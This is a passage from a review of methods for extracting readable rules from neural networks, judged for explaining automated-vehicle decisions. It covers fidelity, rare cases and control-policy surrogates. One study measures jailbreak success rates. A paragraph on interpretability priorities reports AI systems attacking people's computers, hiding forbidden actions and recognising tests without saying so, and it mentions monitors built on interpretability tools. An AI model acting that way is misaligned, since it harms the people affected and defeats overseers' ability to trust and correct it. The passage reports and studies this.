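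### The price of fidelity in rules

Rule sets also grew quickly on the letter data. With CART, the best version of ECLAIRE reached 88.8% fidelity, 3.6 percentage points more than the single tree, but it used about 4,800 rules instead of 1,093. Both sets are too long for anyone to read in full, and the longer one still gave a different answer from the network for about one letter in nine.

Some rules contribute very little. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues extracted rules from only half of the MiniBooNE training samples, the number of rules fell by about half and fidelity dropped by less than half a percentage point. Removing the least reliable quarter of the intermediate rules also did little harm.

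The conditions used to build rules also affect how many rules are needed and how closely they match the network. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* compares two methods that grew trees of the same maximum depth to explain networks that work on graphs. On the PubMed dataset, the method that built its rules from guaranteed reasons for single decisions matched the network on 99.9% of cases with 31 rules, while the other matched it on 69.7% with 153 rules. A long rule set can therefore be a sign that its conditions suit the network badly. In driving, oblique conditions such as time to impact might shorten the rule sets.

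Leandro's claim that extracting rules after training always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap" fits the methods in this section, which learn their rules from samples. It doesn't hold for every method, since Chang and colleagues converted trained networks into exactly equivalent trees.

### NeuroRule: evolving rules to match a network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses artificial evolution instead of tree-growing. The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each one. It builds the next generation from parts of the better rule sets, with random changes that alter thresholds, add conditions or delete whole rules. After 200 generations, it returns the best rule set. A condition can compare an input with a threshold or with another input, and a default rule applies when no other rule does.

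Kodavanti and colleagues call the main score the "accuracy objective", but it measures fidelity, meaning the rules' agreement with the network, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. The published results instead give accuracy against the correct diagnoses, so they do not directly show how well the rules describe the network.

The networks had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and were trained on three medical datasets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The team trained each network only on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and held out the patients with extreme values. This is a useful test for Goodall's purposes, because a crash also tends to involve values at the edge of a network's training data. The network was usually a little more accurate than the rules on ordinary patients, but the rules were more accurate on the extreme ones in seven of nine comparisons. The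 largest gap was on breast cancer, where the network classified 75.9% of the extreme patients correctly and the rules 90.9%.

Kodavanti and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules capture general principles and ignore noise. They may be right, and a hospital could reasonably prefer the rules to the network. But a rule set that beats its network must give a different answer somewhere. If a_R is the accuracy of the rules and a_N that of the network, then

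a_R + a_N − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a_R − a_N|.

Fidelity is at its upper limit if the rules and the network share as many mistakes as possible, and at its lower limit if they share none. For the extreme breast cancer patients, fidelity must therefore lie between 66.8% and 85.0%. The rules disagreed with the network on at least 15% of these patients, and the network was wrong in most of those cases. Zhou's warning about rules that are more accurate than their network applies here. Such rules are not unusual, and many researchers had already reported them by 2004.

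A rule set can also be about as accurate as a network without reproducing its decisions. In one test on ordinary diabetes patients, the network was right for 74.9% and a short rule set for 72.4%. Given only those accuracies, the rules' fidelity, meaning the share of patients for whom they agree with the network, could be anywhere from 47.3% to 97.5%.

That short rule set came from a second experiment, in which evolution also rewarded rule sets with few conditions. On diabetes, the average number of conditions fell from between 101 and 197 to between 6 and 14, with little change in accuracy. On breast cancer, rule sets averaging 1.5 conditions were 94.7% accurate on ordinary patients. The network made no mistakes on those patients, so fidelity was also 94.7%. If one or two conditions can imitate a network that well, the task is probably too easy for the result to be much evidence about driving.

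In a third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues treated the training data as unavailable. They generated random inputs within the range of each variable, recorded the network's outputs, and evolved rules from those. An inspector would be in the same position if a manufacturer let them query a network but not see its data. Accuracy on ordinary patients fell by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points. The team attributes this to the network's unreliable behaviour where it had little training data, which the rules now had to imitate as well. Such rules could help an inspector find unreliable behaviour in unusual situations. But random inputs also include combinations that no patient could have, and rules that describe these are of no use to the reader.

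### xDNN(ASP): keeping the hidden neurons in view

ECLAIRE and NeuroRule produce rules that map inputs directly to outputs, but an engineer repairing a network might also want to know which neurons were involved. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) keeps this information by translating the network into a logic program. Like DeepRED, it works backwards through the layers and grows trees for each one, but it keeps each layer's rules separate instead of merging them.

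One of their examples is a network with two yes/no inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. It has hidden layers of four and two neurons, and the extracted program has six rules. The output is 0 if the value of the first neuron in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise. This happens if the value of the second neuron in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223, as when both inputs are 0, or above 0.746, as when both are 1. An engineer can follow the whole chain, although a threshold such as −0.372 has no meaning outside this network.

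Trieu and Son tested the method with single-hidden-layer networks on 1,000 samples of the ten-input XOR task and on a harder version in which three inputs matter. On the first task, the best network was 96.3% accurate and its program 94%. On the second, the five networks they report were 90.3% to 92.3% accurate and the programs 80.7% to 83.4%. A decision tree trained directly on the harder data was only 52.3% accurate, so the programs recovered something from the networks that the tree had not learned.

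The programs' fidelity to their networks is less clear, because Trieu and Son measure it by comparing the accuracy of the two. A program and a network can both be right 90% of the time and make entirely different mistakes. On the harder task, the best program was 83.4% accurate and its network 91.9%, so the two could have given the same answer in anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of cases.

Trieu and Son counted how often each neuron appeared in the rules, which suggested that only a few of the 128 hidden neurons mattered. They then trained a network with ten hidden neurons, and it was as accurate as the large one. But the program grows in proportion to the network, and they acknowledge that a large program may be hard to inspect by eye. They do not report the number of rules.

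### Bern2Edge: shorter rules, and rules on a chip

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the original. The student's neurons replace ReLU with Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves whose shape the network learns. Each curve can rise and fall several times, and a program can calculate exactly where it turns or starts bending the other way. These points, together with an evenly spaced grid, divide each first-layer neuron's range into intervals.

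Each interval gives an oblique condition, which requires a weighted sum of the inputs to lie between two values. The program combines a few conditions into a candidate rule and keeps it if the student gives the same answer for nearly all the samples the rule covers. It picks a small set of candidates that covers as many samples as possible, then drops the smaller weights from each sum. A shallow decision tree handles any input that no rule covers.

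On the MAGIC data, where the task is to tell gamma rays from background radiation using ten measurements, the method looks much better than ECLAIRE:

| | ECLAIRE | Bern2Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 396 | 44 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.82 | 1.86 |
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Fidelity | 87.4% | 91.8% |

Gamal El-Din and colleagues give ECLAIRE's fidelity on MAGIC as 89.4%, but they seem to have copied the wrong row. In the original ECLAIRE paper, the figure is 87.4% for MAGIC and 89.4% for breast cancer tumour type. With the correct figure, Gamal El-Din and colleagues' own method compares more favourably with ECLAIRE.

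Even so, the comparison is inexact. Each ECLAIRE condition tests a single measurement, whereas a Bern2Edge condition can set upper and lower limits on a weighted sum of three, which takes longer to read. The fidelity figures also refer to different networks, because ECLAIRE's rules imitate an ordinary ReLU network and Bern2Edge's imitate the student. If a manufacturer put the original network in its cars, Bern2Edge's rules would describe the student rather than the network in use.

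A stricter setting reduced the 44 rules to 24 and raised fidelity to 94.6%, but lowered accuracy to 82.8%. The smaller set probably covered fewer of the difficult cases. On census data, where the task is to predict a person's income bracket, the same change lowered coverage from 94.0% to 84.9% in one network and made the rules more accurate on the cases they still covered. The uncovered cases were hard to classify, with the fallback tree right on 72.1% of them and the student network on 71.9%.

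Gamal El-Din and colleagues consider it an advantage that the system can flag an input that no rule covers instead of failing silently. Their own test only partly supports this. They extracted rules from a network trained on incomes in California and applied them to data from Mississippi, Wyoming and West Virginia. Coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.8%, which gives some warning that the data differ. But accuracy on the covered cases also fell, from 80.3% to 76.4%, and the system did not flag those extra mistakes.

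The rules did make some proofs easier. On MAGIC, the team tried to prove, for individual inputs, that small measurement errors could not change the answer. They tested only inputs that the rules covered and classified correctly. With errors of up to 5% of each measurement's usual spread, they could prove this for 42.7% of those inputs using the rules, but for only 16.0% using the student network.

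The team also ran the rules on a reprogrammable chip. For the census task, one rule set needed 151 clock cycles per decision, or less than a millionth of a second. A compressed form of the original network needed 40,305 cycles and about nine times as many multiplier units. The rules were right in 83.1% of cases and the original network in 84.6%. On a smaller, low-power chip, a set of 29 rules used 59 milliwatts. Most of the speed came from shrinking the original network into a student network, which was faster than the rules extracted from it in four of the five designs.

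A car's computer could therefore probably run rules of this size, so the rules could also make the decisions themselves, in place of the network. There would then be no need to check whether they match a network, because the rules and the fallback tree together would fully describe what the system does. However, accuracy would be lower, by about 1.5 percentage points in the census example. Whether such a loss is acceptable in a car depends on which decisions it affects.

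### Rare decisions and average scores

None of these scores is a good measure of performance on rare cases. In ECLAIRE's tumour-type data, 91.3% of the patients have the same type. A single rule that always predicts this type would be right more often than ECLAIRE's 30 rules, which were right for 88.9% of patients, but it would never identify the rarer type.

Crash decisions are far rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that one driving decision in 100,000 is a crash decision, and that a rule set matches the network on every ordinary decision and on none of the crash decisions. Its fidelity is

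1 − 1/100,000 = 99.999%.

This is better than any result in this section, yet the rules would be wrong about everything that Goodall wanted them to explain.

The methods that keep rule sets short make such an outcome more likely. ECLAIRE's trees stop splitting groups of samples below a minimum size, and Bern2Edge discards candidate rules that cover too few samples. NeuroRule's default rule covers the most common class. Kodavanti and colleagues consider it a benefit that the reward for brevity discourages special rules for outliers. Although an outlier in medical data may well be noise, one in driving data may be a crash.

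More testing helps, but ruling out rare disagreements between the rules and the network takes many samples. If the two differ on a share p of all decisions, the chance of seeing no difference in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", under which n samples without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples, all in agreement. MiniBooNE, the largest dataset in the ECLAIRE tests, has 130,065 samples, so even perfect agreement on all of them would only have shown that the rate was below about one in 43,000.

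On the assumption above, three million randomly chosen driving decisions would include about 30 crash decisions. If the rules agreed with the network on all 30, a tester could conclude only that they differ on fewer than about one crash decision in ten. To lower that limit to one in a hundred, the tester would need about 300 crash decisions, or 30 million randomly chosen driving decisions.

Testing crash situations directly would be more efficient. Fidelity is easier to measure than accuracy here, because the tester needs only the network's answer, not the correct one. At the speed of the original census network on the chip, three million queries would take about ten minutes. Choosing the inputs is the difficult part, because the rule of three applies only to the kind of situation that the samples represent. The tester therefore needs a realistic collection of crash situations, including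 types of crash that have not happened yet.

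## Tests on image and language networks

A rule about a single pixel is harder to interpret than a rule about a patient's age, because a pixel has no meaning on its own. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) extracted a rule for handwritten zeros with the condition that one particular pixel has a value below 0.11. The condition is easy to check but explains little by itself, and if the digit moved a few pixels to the left, the same pixel would fall on a different part of the digit. In a car's camera image, a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere and at many sizes, so no fixed set of pixels means "a pedestrian is ahead".

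Readable rules about images therefore need a vocabulary of concepts, such as "wheel" or "pedestrian", and somebody has to check the vocabulary as well as the rules. Suppose researchers find a neuron that is active in pictures of pedestrians, label it "pedestrian", and extract the rule "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake". If the neuron responds to the stripes of a zebra crossing instead, the rule is worded wrongly, and the car may not brake for somebody who crosses elsewhere. The rule can still match the network perfectly in tests that use the neuron's activity to decide whether a pedestrian is ahead. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep networks, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) write that matching concepts to a network's internal activity is "often the bottleneck". Successful systems typically use a small vocabulary suited to the task.

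Boutay and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to supply such a vocabulary for image networks. Both treat each of the network's filters, the small pattern detectors it slides across an image, as either on or off. Townsend and colleagues (2020) assumed that each filter stands for one concept and had people label the filters by hand. Padalkar and colleagues (2024) allowed several concepts per filter and automated the labelling, but somebody must first mark the objects in the images, such as the beds in pictures of bedrooms. Neither method could produce rules about things that people had not labelled.

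The size and design of modern networks are a separate obstacle. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe that most rule extraction methods work only on small networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Methods that merge rules layer by layer, such as DeepRED, also don't transfer well to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Geng, Xing and colleagues designed *NEUROLOGIC* to extract rules directly from deep networks.

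### Rules built from image patches

Boutay and colleagues avoid labelling by building conditions from small squares of the image. For digits and photographs, the procedure is:

1. Cut every image into overlapping squares of 7 by 7 pixels, and train a small network to guess what the whole image shows from one square and its position.
2. Feed these guesses, as probabilities, into a second, larger network together with the original image. The second network makes the final classification.
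3. For each training image, build a rule one condition at a time, always adding the condition that most improves agreement with the second network. Each condition sets a threshold for one probability or one pixel.
4. Rank the rules by how many training images they cover, and select from the top until every training image has a rule.

One rule for the digit 9 has three conditions requiring squares around the loop to look like parts of a 9. A fourth requires a square near the bottom not to look like part of an 8, because an 8 could otherwise satisfy the rule.

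The team tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and faces that were either happy or not.

| | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (FER2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Training images covered by the average rule | 473 | 6 | 23 |
| Reported fidelity on test images | 99.1% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
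| Fidelity on covered images only | 99.0% | 69.0% | 89.9% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Boutay and colleagues count an image that no rule covers as agreement between the rules and the network, which raises the reported fidelity for photographs by more than seven percentage points. The rules are short, averaging three or four conditions. But for photographs there is about one rule for every two training images, so the rule set is closer to a list of examples than to a description of the network.

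According to Boutay and colleagues' figures, when the rules and the network disagreed about a photograph, the network was right in about 88% of cases and the rules in about 4%. In the rest, both were wrong. These results give little support to their suggestion that rules that contradict the network may sometimes be right.

The vocabulary is also weak. The first network identified the right class from only a third of the squares in photographs and half of those in digits. One rule for trucks requires a square that looks like part of a frog and another that looks like part of a ship. Boutay and colleagues think the "frog" square reflects the brown, grey and blue at the front of the truck, and that the edge between the truck and its wheels resembles the edge between a ship and the water. This explanation is plausible, but a reader would have to guess it from the rule, which covers only seven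 training images and one test image.

As with Bern2Edge, the rules describe a network that the team built for the purpose, not one already used in a manufacturer's cars. However, redesigning a network doesn't have to make it much less accurate. On photographs, the new network was right in 92.7% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a standard one.

Computing time would be a bigger problem. Extracting the rules for 50,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels took 52 hours on 48 processors, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs per image. Each photograph gives 676 squares with ten probabilities each, plus 3,072 colour values, or 9,832 inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would give about 12.9 million inputs, so extraction for the same number of images and classes would take almost eight years on the same processors. Larger or more widely spaced squares would shorten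 this time but would also blur small or distant objects.

### Rules about words

Language networks must handle a great many words, though words seem easier to work with than images because each one already means something. In *Rule Extraction from Fake News Classifiers*, Iqbal and Howe (2026) used a dataset with 12,569 input dimensions. Even if each dimension could only be a yes or a no, there would be about 10³⁷⁸³ possible inputs. They therefore queried the classifiers from outside, examined whether all the dimensions were necessary, and built a model from Boolean functions (combinations of "and", "or" and "not") that uses fewer dimensions. Reducing the inputs makes the rules easier to read, but the rules cannot include anything the researchers left out.

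The meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "The driver saw the pedestrian" and "the pedestrian saw the driver" contain the same words but describe different events. Transformers handle such differences with attention layers, in which each position in a text draws on earlier positions. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights that set how much each earlier position contributes. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from these heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*.

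They first used a standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, to split each head's activity into features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each pair of input features, a program then calculates two scores from the network's weights. The attention score measures how strongly a later word directs the head to an earlier one, and the value score measures how much the earlier word raises or lowers the output feature. The scores give three kinds of rule:

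- A skip-gram rule raises the feature when two items occur in order. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule lowers it. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns is more frequent.

A hypothetical example shows how the three are related. A sentence mentions Toronto and Montreal once each before "speaks". The head puts 30% of its attention on Toronto, which raises the "English" feature by 1, and 70% on Montreal, which lowers it by 0.5. The sum is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the feature stays off. If the sentence mentions Toronto twice, the two mentions together get 6/13 of the attention and Montreal gets 7/13, so the sum is about 0.19 and the feature turns on.

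About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Later layers needed more rules, and the fit was generally worse. Absence rules were common even in the first layer, although the paper gives their share of features as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another.

The test was fairly easy because, for each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the 100 texts that activated it most strongly with 100 random texts that did not activate it at all. In ordinary text, features are often only weakly active, and most are off most of the time. Suppose a rule detects 90% of the cases in which a feature is active and wrongly predicts activity in 5% of the others. About 95% of its positive predictions would be right in a balanced test, but fewer than 2% would be right if the feature were active at only one position in a thousand.

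Absence rules also expose a weakness in the usual way of naming features, which is to read the texts that activate them most. Friedman and colleagues point out that these texts rarely show exceptions. A researcher using this method would miss the Montreal exception, because the feature is off in the Montreal texts, and would label the feature "English after a Canadian city". An engineer could make the same mistake with a driving network. If a feature labelled "pedestrian" turned off whenever the person carried a large box, none of the images that activated it most would reveal the problem.

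### Linking rules to neurons in a language model

A rule that matches a network's answers does not show which part of the network produced them. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, tried to connect the two with a method called MechaRule. By "neuron" they mean one number in the output of a feed-forward layer, the other main type of layer in a transformer. The method has four stages:

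1. A language model compares prompts that the tested model got right with prompts it got wrong, and proposes yes/no tests that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A program keeps the most useful tests and combines them into if-then rules.
2. For each rule, the program selects a varied sample of prompts that match the rule and prompts that do not. It then estimates each neuron's contribution to the difference between them and makes a shortlist.
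3. The program switches off a large group of shortlisted neurons by setting each to its average value, and counts how many answers change. If the true share could plausibly be 20% or more in either sample, it splits the group in half and tests both halves. Otherwise it discards the whole group. It repeats this until only single neurons are left.
4. For each remaining neuron, the program learns a new rule that predicts which answers will change when that neuron is switched off.

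The third stage tests neurons in groups, much as labs test pooled blood samples. If only one of 1,024 neurons matters, and groups without it have no effect, repeated halving finds it in 21 tests instead of 1,024.

Sovrano and colleagues tested three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The two main tasks were arithmetic with two whole numbers below 300 and jailbreaking, which means altering prompts to try to get a harmful answer from the model. In the table, a "reliable rule" is one that scored at least 0.70 on prompts held back for testing, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

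| Task | Model | Correct answers or successful jailbreaks | Influential neurons found | Neurons with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 |
| Jailbreaking | GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 |

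Of the 1,749 neurons, 399 had a reliable rule. The rules from the first stage helped the search only slightly. The team still found 342 such neurons when they divided the prompts by the model's internal activity instead of by rules. They found 124 when they used deliberately scrambled rules.

The search found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the work of testing each one. It found only 66% of all the neurons that met the 20% threshold, and it did badly at finding neurons that correct wrong answers when switched off. In the larger Qwen2 model, 168 neurons each corrected a substantial share of wrong arithmetic answers when switched off, but the search found only 11 of these neurons. It can miss them because switching off a whole group can hide the benefit of switching off one member, and the program then discards the group. This matters for repairs because an engineer would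 be looking for those neurons.

The vocabulary is more reliable than in the image studies. The language model only suggests tests, and a program must be able to compute each one, so "divisible by 3" has the same meaning in the program as it does for the reader. Arithmetic is unusually well suited to this approach. No simple program can decide whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, and using another neural network to decide would bring back the original problem.

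MechaRule's final rules also differ from those Goodall wanted. They have the form "if the prompt meets this condition, switching off this neuron changes the answer", so they describe the effect of interfering with the network, not what the intact network does. Such a rule can show that the network needs a neuron to produce an answer, but not how it produces that answer. In one early layer of the larger Qwen2 model, switching off a single neuron left at most 3% of previously correct arithmetic answers still correct. That neuron is necessary, but its effect is so general that it explains little about how the model adds or multiplies. Sovrano and colleagues accept that their evidence shows only necessity, and that a readable trigger does not prove that the mechanism behind it works by rules.

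It can be unclear which neurons matter. For the same model and task, the estimates used for the shortlist put 37 of the 50 most important neurons in one late layer and none in two early layers, but switching neurons off put 42 of the top 50 in those two early layers. The number of neurons with any extracted rule also fell from 135 to 50 when the team used replacement values that had occurred in the model instead of averages. A crash investigator who wanted to blame a particular neuron would first need to justify the choice of method.

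### Where the research effort has gone

Stan and colleagues selected 273 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, from about 50,000 records. They sorted the studies into rule extraction and similar work on trained networks (79 studies), methods that add symbolic knowledge during training (71), and hybrids, whose symbolic parts are built into the network (123). The Truth Table networks of Benamira and colleagues follow the same idea as the hybrids.

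| | 2020–2022 | 2023–June 2025 | Studies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction after training | 37 | 35 | 12.3 → 14.0 |
| Knowledge added during training | 18 | 42 | 6.0 → 16.8 |
| Hybrids | 46 | 69 | 15.3 → 27.6 |

Stan and colleagues conclude that work on extraction has reached a plateau. The second period is six months shorter, so the yearly rate rose slightly, but extraction's share of the studies fell from 37% to 24%. The categories are also not entirely clear-cut, since the review lists a paper by Fischer and Vreeken and another by Ghosh and colleagues as hybrids in one place and as extraction in another.

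These counts measure research effort, not how well the methods work. A plateau could mean that extraction has matured, that researchers have given up on it, or that they now publish similar work under another name, such as mechanistic interpretability. The counts also exclude preprints and cover all uses of deep networks, so they are weak evidence about vehicles. The review's observations about quality are more useful. Short rule lists often achieve high fidelity on tabular data, but on images, rule sets either become too large to read or cover only part of the network's behaviour, as Boutay and colleagues found with photographs.

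Some hybrids address the vocabulary problem by design. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, and rules then explain the decision using those concepts. The rules cannot refer to a concept outside the set, and Stan and colleagues warn that the network may pass extra information through the named concepts, so that they no longer mean what their labels suggest. Many automated vehicles already have a similar structure, in which one part of the software detects objects and another decides how to respond. Rules for the second part could use "pedestrian" and "distance" as inputs, but they would not explain why the first part had missed a pedestrian. An end-to-end driving model, which goes from sensor data to a driving path or control command, may have no such list of objects.

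Researchers who study the largest models have also become less interested in explaining them completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and more urgent problems have appeared. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents need explaining, much as Goodall wanted crashes explained. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change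 a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to specific problems on which it could measure progress.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One language model describes the activity, and another reconstructs it from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful or readable descriptions, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools of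 this kind, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Such a description can use any words in ordinary language, but it is not a rule. It covers the model's activity at one moment, so it contains no condition that anyone could test on other inputs and no claim that a solver could prove. It might help Goodall's engineer after a crash, but an inspector could not use it to rule out a hidden preference. The change of direction at Anthropic and DeepMind makes a complete rule set for a very large driving model seem less likely. It is much weaker evidence about a network that chooses among a few crash manoeuvres using a dozen measurements, because such a network could be a million times smaller than the models those teams study.

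## Simulation tests on control and driving networks

A driving network's output, unlike a classifier's, affects its next input, because steering left changes what the sensors measure a moment later. Researchers call such a network a policy, a function that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and an algorithm adjusts its weights to earn more reward, such as points for distance covered without a crash.

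If a surrogate replaces the network as the controller, small differences between their actions can build up. Suppose a decision tree learns to imitate a lane-keeping network from recordings of its driving. The network drives well, so nearly all the recordings show a car near the middle of the lane. At one bend the tree steers slightly too far, and the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, where the tree had few training examples. Its next action is worse, and the car leaves the road, even though the tree matched the network in 99.9% of the recorded moments.

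At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving takes T = 600 decisions. If the tree gets a fraction ε = 0.001 of them wrong but always recovers, it makes εT = 0.6 wrong decisions a minute on average. If its first mistake instead makes every later decision that minute wrong, the average is about 149. For small ε, this second average grows roughly as εT²/2, so a drive twice as long has about four times as many wrong decisions.

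This build-up affects only some uses of extracted rules. It matters if a manufacturer wants the rules to drive the car, or if an engineer wants to know what the car would have done over the next three seconds had the pedestrian stepped out earlier. It does not matter when an engineer wants to explain one decision, because the engineer applies the rules to the recorded input.

### Retraining on the states the surrogate reaches

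The usual remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011:

1. Record the network driving, and train a tree on the recorded states and actions.
2. Let the tree drive, and record the states it reaches, including those near the edge of the road.
3. Query the network for the action it would take in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new tree, and repeat from step 2.

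Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, refined this procedure in an algorithm called VIPER. DAgger treats all states as equally important, whereas VIPER gives each state s the weight

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts as usual from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a and then acts as usual. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action. If that loss is 2 points on an empty road and 1,000 points with a pedestrian ahead, VIPER picks the pedestrian state for training 500 times as often.

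This could help with rare crash decisions, which an average fidelity score can miss. But the weights come from reward estimates based on the network itself. If the network wrongly rates a dangerous situation as harmless, that situation gets little weight, and the tree may leave out the fault an investigator is looking for.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels. A tree with 769 nodes played perfectly, while plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. But a tree for the "half-cheetah", a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than the network it was extracted from.

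They also constructed an example in which fidelity is misleading. In effect, the network walks left along a corridor and turns off at one door to collect a reward. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, but earns nothing. Another surrogate, which always walks right, collects a nearly equal reward at the other end despite disagreeing with the network almost everywhere. VIPER's weighting favours the second surrogate, which is sensible if the surrogate will replace the network. An investigator would learn little about the network from either, since neither includes the turn at the door.

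In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that won every test game. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. But the proof does not cover the original network. If engineers had extracted the tree to explain that network, they would have repaired a fault that the network did not have.

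Later methods still use the retraining loop. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits ten trees in succession and adds 10,000 recorded steps each time. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also starts by training a tree with DAgger.

### ORCAID: oblique regions with a formula in each

Steering and braking are continuous, so an ordinary tree, which gives one fixed action at each end point, needs many end points to imitate a smooth response. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, instead divide the possible states into regions with oblique boundaries and give each region a linear formula for the action. The method has five steps:

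1. **Sampling.** The program runs the network and groups the states it visits into clusters. It then creates new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres, and queries the network for its action in each. Clustering stops the most frequently visited states from dominating the data, and the noise supplies examples slightly off the network's usual path.
2. **Splitting.** The program looks for an oblique boundary such that a linear formula fits the network's actions well on each side. It tries many random boundaries, improves the best one by an evolutionary search if necessary, and then splits each side again until the fit is good enough or the tree reaches a set depth.
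3. **Simplifying.** It drops inputs that contribute little to a region's formula.
4. **Merging.** It joins neighbouring regions if a single formula fits both nearly as well, and simplifies the combined conditions.
5. **Retraining.** It lets the rules act, keeps the states in which their action differs greatly from the network's, and fits the rules again with the extra data. It stops when the reward falls or no such states remain.

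For a simulated car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the method produced just two rules. With the position x and speed v rescaled, one rule sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 in one region, and the other sets it to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other region. These rules performed as well as the network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and with Cubist, an older program whose rules have axis-parallel conditions and linear formulas. All three methods used retraining. Continuous actions rarely match exactly, so they measured fidelity by the mean squared error between the surrogate's action and the network's. Each cell below gives the surrogate's reward as a share of the network's, the mean squared error in thousandths, and the model size, which is the total number of conditions and numbers in the rules.

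| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98%; 17; 24 | 99%; 20; 185 | 97%; 22; 49 |
| Pendulum | 92%; 24; 59 | 93%; 37; 1,625 | 95%; 21; 250 |
| Lunar lander | 90%; 71; 316 | 39%; 102; 4,099 | 88%; 64; 1,161 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84%; 15; 19 | 85%; 7; 848 | 82%; 8; 27 |
| Double pendulum | 103%; 12; 146 | 5%; 42; 4,147 | 69%; 12; 1,595 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 80%; 3; 457 | 56%; 7; 3,328 | 81%; 2; 4,820 |
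| Swimmer | 90%; 59; 62 | 95%; 58; 2,384 | 101%; 36; 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89%; 51; 720 | 17%; 56; 4,238 | 86%; 46; 850 |
| Half-cheetah | 78%; 51; 3,215 | 47%; 72; 6,032 | 85%; 42; 7,500 |

ORCAID's models were the smallest of the three on every task and always earned at least 78% of the network's reward. The claim that they also represent the network more accurately is harder to defend, because Cubist had a smaller error on seven of the nine tasks. On the double pendulum, the two had the same error, but ORCAID earned as much reward as the network while Cubist earned almost a third less. Average error does not show whether mistakes happen at harmless moments or just as the pendulum is about to topple.

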